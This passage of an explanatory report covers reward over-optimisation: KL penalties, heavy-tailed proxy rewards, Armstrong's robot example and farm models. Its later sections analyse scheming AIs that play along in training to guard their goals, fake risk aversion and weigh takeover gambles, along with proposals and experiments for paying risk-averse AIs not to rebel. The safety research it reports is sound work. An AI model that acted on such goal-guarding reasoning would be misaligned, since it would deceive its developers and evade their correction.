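With the reliable rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about eight percentage points and barely affected the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's performance collapsed when it was trained without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this. These results fit developers' choices. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept one for stability.

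The gradient penalty in the last row is an alternative to a KL penalty, and it does not tie the model to its starting point. It steers training away from sharp peaks, where a slight change to the model's parameters would change the proxy's score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks often come from errors in the proxy. The penalty would not help against a broad peak that comes from such an error, and they warn that it could even lead training towards one.

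### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail no matter how strong it is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the chance that an ordinary output scores above *t* is 1/*t*². A new policy behaves like the reference, except that one time in 1,000 it produces an output that scores above 10,000. Such outputs score 20,000 on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 20, while its KL divergence is only about 0.01. A second policy otherwise behaves like the reference but produces an output that scores above a million one time in 100,000. Its average score also rises by about 20, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015. Because the second policy departs from the reference so rarely, its true value is almost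 the same as the reference's unless the extreme outputs are extremely good or bad.

By contrast, if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the bad policies exist, and that training may never find them. When they searched for text that would fool one reward model, the best example they found was so improbable under the reference that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

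*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tested the prediction on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on the scores of a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To make the tails heavier, they raised the small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept the signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Under a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

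They then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, a related family that penalizes large increases in the probability of any single output much more heavily. With these, the stronger model's scores usually rose and levelled off. The formulas for the best policy suggest why. Under a KL penalty, each extra point of score multiplies an output's probability by a constant, whereas under a Rényi penalty of order 2, the probability rises only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, so one absurd score has far less influence.

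The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a model to attack a reward model with sequences of meaningless text fragments. In that experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's own weaknesses. Neither experiment shows that heavy tails are normal in reward models.

Kwa and colleagues mention putting upper and lower limits on the reward for each output as another remedy. This works if extreme scores are mostly errors, but it creates a new error if extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one. The limits also have to apply to each output rather than to the average score. Otherwise, a policy can nearly reach the maximum average with a few extreme outputs and keep the penalty small by behaving like the reference policy the rest of the time.

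### Staying close while losing variety

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a model's answers both varied and sensible. In training on mathematics or code, an answer typically gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model that always gives the same right answer then gets as much reward as one that gives many different right answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a KL penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty weakens, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of its right answers unchanged.

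A real model cannot represent every possible policy, so training may have to settle for a flawed one. Dymetman gives a toy example with five answers, three of them right. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps almost the original mix of right answers. The other is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher whenever the penalty strength is below about 0.064. Reducing the penalty to gain accuracy therefore moves training towards a corner, even though the ideal optimum is far from one.

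*ARMOR* (2026) reports signs of this in language models. The usual KL penalty is large when the new model gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. KL divergence in the other direction is large when the new model has dropped answers that the reference used to give. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced the first divergence but reduced the second much more slowly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues mathematically that neither direction reliably keeps a model from settling on a few strategies, and tests a penalty that balances the strategies directly.

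### A robot that is 50.1% sure

The agent, as well as the designer, can be uncertain about the objective, assigning a probability to each of several possible reward functions. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong considers a robot on a row of three squares. One possible reward function gives 1 for each turn the robot spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

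Armstrong argues that this behaviour is correct, although it looks like a bad case of over-optimisation. Over 100 turns, staying left has an expected reward of about 50, while shuttling from end to end earns about 25 because the robot spends half its turns on the centre square. Someone who cares only about the right square, and does not yet know which square the robot will think more likely, should also want the robot to commit to one, since an even chance of 100 turns on the right square is better than a certain 25.

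According to Armstrong, people find the policy alarming because they know things about their values that the example leaves out, such as that value has diminishing returns. Suppose that after *n* turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + ln *n*), and that the robot gives less weight to later turns. The best policy then visits both squares infinitely often, however small the probability of either reward function.

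A robot that switches squares infinitely often may still switch very rarely. If we ignore the turn it takes to cross the centre, it should switch once the next turn on its current square, weighted by probability, is worth less than the first turn on the other. If it is 50.1% sure of the left square, it switches almost at once. At 90% it first stays there for about 3,000 turns, and at 99% for more than 10^42. Mild curvature therefore greatly changes what a nearly undecided agent does but hardly affects a confident one.

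Armstrong concludes that people need not fear these effects unduly if four conditions hold:

1. The agent weights all the candidate reward functions by their probabilities instead of maximising only the likeliest.
2. The right reward function is among the candidates and does not get a lower probability than it deserves, for example because it is complex.
3. The candidates are on comparable scales.
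4. If the right reward function has diminishing returns, the agent's version of it has them too.

The third condition matters because a candidate with a probability of 1% and rewards of up to 1,000 would otherwise outweigh one with a probability of 99% and rewards of up to 1. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. Not meeting it is like leaving a good out of a proxy, and more curvature does not fix that.

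When some of the conditions fail, the damage depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies where the agent cannot do better on one reward function without doing worse on another. If the boundary is rounded, the best policy is usually somewhere in the middle and small errors move it slightly, but if the boundary is flat, small errors can move it from one end to the other. This is the earlier contrast between curved and flat-sided feasible sets, with reward functions in place of goods.

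Armstrong adds a square that is a good compromise between the two reward functions, giving 0.7 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The robot goes there because the expected reward is 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for staying left. But the robot also goes there if the square gives 1.5 under the first function and −0.1 under the second, and it then scores lower on the second function than if it had done nothing.

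Commenters on the essay raised two problems. First, the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to learn, and a wrong rate brings back a milder form of the same trouble. Second, averaging over several possible rates can make things worse. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a good's marginal value stays at 1 and a 99% chance that it falls to 1/*n* after *n* units. After a million units, the average marginal value is still about 0.01, nearly all of it from the possibility the agent considers unlikely. Armstrong replied that one could rescale the candidates so that the slowest rates do not dominate, but this leaves open how to choose the scale.

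Rohin Shah raised the other problem, which is that the argument assumes the robot cannot learn. If it could spend one turn finding out which square is right, it would get 99 turns of reward out of 100 instead of an expected 50. An agent that can still learn about its goal should usually do so before committing. Curvature would make the robot divide its time more evenly, but the robot would still waste about half of that time.

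### Curved costs in farm models

Agricultural economists faced a similar problem long before language models, when they used linear programming to predict what farmers would plant if prices or subsidies changed. A vertex solution can include only as many crops as there are binding constraints, so the models predicted two or three crops where real farmers grew many. Modellers could match what farmers actually planted by limiting each crop to its observed area, but then the predictions could hardly change in response to a new policy.

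In 1995, the economist Richard Howitt published a method called positive mathematical programming, which uses those limits once and then discards them. Suppose a region has 100 hectares, with 60 under wheat and 40 under barley. Wheat earns $300 per hectare after costs and barley $250, so the linear model plants only wheat. The method has three steps:

1. Limit each crop to its observed area and solve the linear model. One more hectare of wheat in place of barley would add $50, so the limit on wheat has a value of $50 per hectare.
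2. Treat the $50 as a sign of a cost that the model has missed, such as poorer soil on the next field. Replace the constant cost of wheat with a rising one, so that the 60th hectare earns $250 while the average over all 60 is still $300. The earnings of the *x*th hectare are then 350 − 1.67*x*.
3. Remove the limits and solve the curved model. It plants 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of barley, as the farmers did.

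If barley's earnings rise to $260, the optimal wheat area under the curved model falls from 60 hectares to 54. Under the linear model without limits, the optimal plan stays all wheat until barley's earnings pass $300, then switches to all barley.

One year of data does not determine how strong the curvature should be. Suppose the modeller assumes that earnings from wheat fall from $300 on the first hectare to $250 on the 60th. This model also reproduces the observed areas exactly, but when earnings from barley rise to $260, the wheat area falls to 48 hectares, twice the change in the previous model. Reproducing the observed areas is no evidence that the curvature is right, because the method guarantees that fit. Choosing between the two models requires data on how farmers responded to earlier price changes.

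### Choosing what to curve, and how much

The first choice is which quantity to curve. An entropy or KL penalty curves the probabilities of whole outcomes. That is different from curving the amounts of goods within an outcome. Take the square-root version of the two-good example, where the best split is worth 7.07. An agent that spreads its 100 units 55/45 gets 7.06. One that puts everything into *x* with a probability of 55% and everything into *y* with a probability of 45% gets only 4.99 on average. The penalty on probabilities makes the second agent less predictable, but every outcome it produces is still at a corner. Balance within each outcome still requires diminishing returns on each good. (Training an agent to value extra resources less is a third option, and mainly affects which gambles it accepts.)

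*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty, which discourages changes in the mix of correct answers but leaves the model free to give fewer wrong ones. In tests on mathematics, this kept the correct answers varied and held back accuracy less than an ordinary KL penalty did. The method requires a reliable way to tell which answers are correct, so it is least useful when the proxy is in doubt.

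The strength, *β*, must then be chosen relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving *β*. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for text-to-image generation and 0.02 for image editing, because editing allows fewer options and collapses more easily. If the rewards of two equally common options differed by 0.02, those strengths would give splits of 88/12 and 73/27.

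For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman suggests choosing a target share of right answers and calculating *β* from it. By the ratio formula, the odds of a right answer are the reference model's odds times exp(1/*β*). If the reference model is right 20% of the time, a target of 90% requires a *β* of about 0.28, and a target of 99% requires about 0.17. For other rewards, *β* could be chosen based on how large an error the penalty should withstand and how rare the overrated outputs are under the reference model, as in the calculation with the worthless answer.

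Formulas for the optimum also leave out the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues tried resetting the reference to the current model at regular intervals. In theory, ten resets at strength 0.1 lead to the same optimum as one run at strength 0.01. But the resets did better on a summarisation task than any fixed strength they tried, so a designer has to test a setting as well as calculate it.

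A wrong choice of strength can show up during training. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy rises as the model changes, jumped when a model began to exploit its judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses that exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in that model's internal representation, and uses a count of these outliers to guide the choice of settings. Both signals can miss a broad error that looks ordinary.

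The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating with human judgements not used in training, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Repeating the training at several penalty strengths makes these checks more informative. If the independent score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, the penalty was too strong. If the proxy keeps rising while the independent score falls, the penalty has become too weak. If the independent score is poor at every strength, the designer should look for an omitted good or a faulty reward instead of adjusting the curvature.

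## Estimating what curvature in an AI's own goals changes

People who suspect that an AI's goals are slightly wrong want to know how much value they would lose if it acted on them. An AI in training can estimate a similar loss for itself, because further training may change its goals (goal drift) and the changed version will act on the new ones. If the AI would lose a lot of value by its present standards, it has a reason to prevent the change. The best way to do so may be to behave well until its developers can no longer alter it.

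### Good behaviour as self-protection

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility. It defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes an AI to care about results. An AI has a reason to protect its goals only if they reach beyond the current episode, and such goals could arise by accident. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It might come to want as many coins as possible over all time, because as long as it doesn't know that other episodes exist, it will behave the same way as if it wanted coins only now. At that stage, developers can still offer the AI more coins later in exchange for coins now, and penalise it for accepting.

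Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, breaks the usual argument for scheming into three steps:

1. An AI with a long-term goal benefits if powerful agents in the future share that goal.
2. If the AI aims for high reward during training, the goals that survive will suit it better than if it does not. This is the goal-guarding hypothesis.
3. The surviving goals will later gain enough power, with a high enough probability, to make the effort worthwhile.

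In the strict version of the second step, the AI's goals stop changing once it starts playing along. Carlsmith doubts this and compares the AI to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks, because motives and skills are hard to separate.

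Katja Grace pointed out another problem to Carlsmith. If an AI would play along with training whether it wanted paperclips or staples, training wouldn't preserve one goal over the other. The AI's goal could then change from paperclips to staples, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to play along.

In the looser version, the AI's goals keep changing somewhat, but the AI still prefers the result to what would happen if it didn't cooperate. Carlsmith notes that this version is in tension with the claim that value is fragile, because an AI that accepts the claim and expects extreme optimisation would have to worry about small changes to its own goals.

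### When protection pays

The earlier inequality also applies when the AI's present goals are the true objective and its successor's goals are the proxy. When drift changes marginal values by at most *e*, the AI loses at most *e* times the width of the feasible set if its present goals are linear, and at most *e*²/(2*m*) if they are strongly concave.

Stopping the drift completely is worthwhile only if the loss from the drift is larger than the expected loss from stopping it. Suppose the AI expects to control 100 units of a resource after training, and drift will change its weights on *x* and *y* from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.49. It can prevent this, but its developers may notice and replace its goals with ones it considers worthless. The next table gives the loss from accepting the drift, as a percentage of the best attainable value.

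| AI's present goal | Limit from the inequality | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Square-root (amounts between 40 and 60) | 0.11% | 0.08% |

The linear AI gains from protecting its goals if the chance of discovery is below 3.9%. The square-root AI gains only if that chance is below 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250. If the AI knew only the limits, it could conclude that protection was pointless above a risk of 7.8% in the linear case or 0.11% in the square-root case, but not that it was worthwhile below those levels.

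A linear AI isn't always the more protective of the two. If each weight drifts by only 0.005, *y* still has the larger weight, so the linear AI's successor makes the same choice and nothing is lost.

Small drifts can also add up. Suppose each round of training moves 0.02 of weight from *y* to *x*. Ten rounds then change the square-root AI's weights from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.69 and 0.31. Each round lowers utility by at most 0.08%, judged by the weights before that round, but the total loss is about 7%, judged by the original weights. This matters because the AI that wants to escape may not be the one that gets the chance. Carlsmith imagines a model that can't escape, followed two generations later by one that can. The first model's goal would have to carry over through the training of both successors, or arise in them independently.

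### Changes that break the estimate

Drift can cause errors similar to those that make a proxy worse than the estimate suggests. The square-root AI loses 31% if training deletes *y* from its goals, and it may lose everything if its goal changes from paperclips to staples. The estimate also fails if the drift removes the curvature, or if the drift matters only once the successor has far more power.

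The direction of the change can matter as much as its size. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training turns a paperclip maximiser into an AI that wants only blue paperclips. If paint adds 10% to the cost of a paperclip, the original AI loses about 9% of its paperclips, since it values blue ones as much as any others. If training instead turned an AI that wanted only blue paperclips into one that wanted paperclips of any colour, the original AI would lose almost everything it valued, because its successor wouldn't paint them.

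Curvature can strengthen the motive to scheme. Suppose training will erase an AI's goals unless it plays along, but will only swap its two weights if it does. Playing along preserves 96.1% of the attainable value for the linear AI and 99.92% for the square-root AI. Both have a strong reason to scheme, and the square-root AI has slightly more to gain as a share of its best outcome. Concave goals make an AI less likely to resist small corrections, but they don't make it accept the loss of its goals.

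### Curvature in the total

An AI's willingness to scheme also depends on what it could get without scheming. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. It can make a dozen during training before its developers catch and modify it, or it can play along for a chance to take over and make 10^70. It chooses the gamble even if success is very unlikely. An AI that just wants to make at least one paperclip would have little reason to wait, since it could make one during training.

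An AI that values each further paperclip less than the last falls between these cases. If a failed takeover produces no paperclips, attempting a takeover is worthwhile to this AI when the chance of success exceeds the value of 12 paperclips divided by the value of 10^70.

| Value of *n* paperclips | Chance of success needed to justify the gamble |
|---|---|
| *n* | about 1 in 10^69 |
| √*n* | about 1 in 3 × 10^34 |
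| ln(1 + *n*) | 1.6% |
| *n*/(*n* + 1) | 92% |

The square root is strictly concave, but an AI with that goal would gamble on almost any chance of success. The last AI is cautious because its value has an upper limit and a dozen paperclips already bring it close to that limit.

All four AIs make only paperclips, just as the agent that maximised the logarithm of a weighted total still spent everything on one good. Curvature changes only which gambles and deals they accept.

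### Paying an AI not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might then prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Thornley and MacAskill see this as an extra line of defence if attempts to give an AI the right goals fail. Their main example uses the function

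*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. The function is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.99 at about $460, and it never reaches 1.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it enormous wealth, worth almost exactly 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling is therefore worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, its developers promise to pay it *x* dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep the promise. Cooperating is worth

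0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)).

The two options are equally good when 1 − e^(−0.01*x*) = 0.50/0.51. This gives e^(−0.01*x*) = 1/51, and so

*x* = 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.2.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand more than 50/51, about 98%, of everything it could gain by taking over.

More generally, if the chance of a successful takeover is *s* and the chance of payment is *p*, the offer has to exceed 100 ln(*p*/(*p* − *s*)) dollars.

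| Chance of takeover | Chance of payment | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $71 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 99% | 98% | no offer is enough |

The AI cares much more about whether it will get the money than about how much it will get. Its existing savings don't affect the choice if it keeps them in every case, because adding the same amount to every outcome multiplies every e^(−0.01*w*) by the same number. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, so the AI doesn't take larger risks as it gets richer.

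At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally. Developers could also pay for specific services, such as safety research or an admission that the AI is misaligned. If a task would cut an AI's chance of taking over from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the risk-averse AI would do it for $1.99.

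Thornley and MacAskill want developers to pay AIs in real resources rather than points. An AI could be risk-averse about points but still value paperclips linearly, and so still gamble for the universe. Money is harder to separate from its other goals. An AI that values paperclips linearly, can turn every dollar into the same number of paperclips, and acts rationally on accurate beliefs must be risk-neutral about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse about dollars must therefore change one of these conditions. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that the AI's values would change, since irrationality or false beliefs about money would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

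Even so, the training would not make those values correct. The AI would still spend its pay on paperclips, and if it took over, it would still fill the universe with them. But it would take fewer risks to prevent a minor change to its goals. Suppose it expects to have $1,000, and drift would waste 3.9% of this by its present standards. The drift would reduce its utility by only about 0.002%, so it wouldn't try to prevent the drift if doing so carried even a 1 in 40,000 chance of ending up with nothing. If training replaced its goals entirely, though, it would lose nearly all its utility, just as a linear AI would.

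### Too powerful, too cautious

Payments don't deter an AI from rebelling if it is nearly certain that it would succeed. An AI sure of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful AI might exceed that threshold, or might doubt its developers' promises enough to rebel at a lower one. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that earlier, less powerful AIs would take the deals and help to align the later ones.

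Risk aversion can vary widely. If the AI's is 10,000 times weaker (0.000001 instead of 0.01), it is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000. The payment needed then rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which developers might still be able to afford for a very capable AI.

Too much risk aversion can also be a problem, because it can make an AI prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, less certain gain from cooperating. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10. With the risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals.

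The function also has no lower limit, so losses weigh far more than gains. Losing $1,000 from a starting point of zero gives a utility of about −22,000, while no gain can add more than 1. The AI would therefore refuse any prize, however large, that came with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1,000.

Risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI with certain goals. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and think it fits better with goals such as following instructions within fixed rules.

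### Objections to the proposal

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether risk aversion would remove "warning shots", failed rebellions that alert people to the danger. The worry was that risk-averse AIs might cooperate until they were strong enough to be sure of winning. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That evidence might persuade fewer people than a real takeover attempt, but waiting for a real attempt risks letting it succeed.

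An AI might also doubt that honest work would save it. Thornley considers an AI that expects a 99% chance of catastrophe if it gives its developers honest advice. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which it achieves nothing. Honest advice can still be the better option if the AI can "bank" its pay by spending it on its goals before the catastrophe, for example by making some paperclips. It needs at least a 49.5% chance of doing this, because the chance of a catastrophe with nothing banked is then no more than 50%. Thornley thinks that almost all goals allow for banking. The argument is weaker for an AI whose goals depend on how the world looks in the distant future, although Thornley suggests that it could try to launch paperclips into space.

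An AI that already wants a vast amount of resources and understands how training works might also fake risk aversion to stop training from changing its goals (goal-guarding). Thornley and MacAskill concede that such an AI would try to scheme its way through training and then rebel, but they reply that developers may be able to instil risk aversion before the AI can scheme. They cite an experiment in which one pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose risk-aversely between gambles. This makes it plausible that risk aversion could be instilled early, but it doesn't show that the trait would survive the rest of a long training run.

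They also argue that an AI would not reason its way out of its risk aversion. Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, even though it looks foolish, so nobody can exploit the AI through inconsistent choices. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set, so repeating a gamble doesn't make it acceptable. These arguments address changes that come from the AI's own reflection, but further training could still weaken its risk aversion.

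The most serious doubt is whether an AI trained to be risk-averse would remain so when it had a real chance to take over the world. In the EA Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter said the proposal was a better-than-average idea for preventing takeover, but that they would be surprised if current techniques made it work for a superintelligence. The reply was that success is uncertain but likely enough to make the approach worth pursuing.

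### From small prizes to astronomical ones

Developers can afford to train an AI with small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how well risk aversion carries over from low stakes to extremely high ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. One option, "Cooperate", was the best choice for an agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

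| Method | What it does | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teaches the model to imitate worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions where several options tie for best | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Teaches the model to prefer better answers to worse ones | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

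Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a reward model to score reasoning about gambles, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or too cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time. Recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it, so this figure is not comparable with the rates in the table.

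A rise from 2% to 70% is large, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If an AI had five opportunities to rebel and an independent 70% chance of cooperating at each, it would cooperate at all five only 17% of the time.

The high-stakes questions are also simpler in one respect, because enormous prizes are each worth almost exactly 1 to the target agent, so the model can choose correctly by comparing only the probabilities. A model that always picked the safest option might do well without having learned the right degree of risk aversion.

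In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of shortcut. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the statement that it is "risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the description in its instructions then served as the teacher for a copy without it. The training used open-ended situations and no menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, so the models were never trained on the format of the test.

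Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the original test, character training was competitive with training directly on the test's format. They then changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the older methods. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of character training, because it uses the best of twelve versions. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

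When the researchers let models divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained by the older methods often put everything into the gamble. By contrast, the largest Gemma model, after character training, was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. A model can therefore pass the main test and still be far from the target function.

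The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Changes in traits such as seeking power were smaller or less consistent, and general knowledge and reasoning scores changed little. An attempt to add curvature to an AI's goals can therefore cause some goal drift.

Neither set of experiments measured whether the models had the right goals. In an example question from Dhoot and colleagues, the model has its own bank account, can spend the money on anything, and does not have to say what it would buy. A model that wanted paperclips could get the same score as one that wanted to follow instructions. Letting AIs spend real payments, as Thornley and MacAskill suggest, could help distinguish the two.
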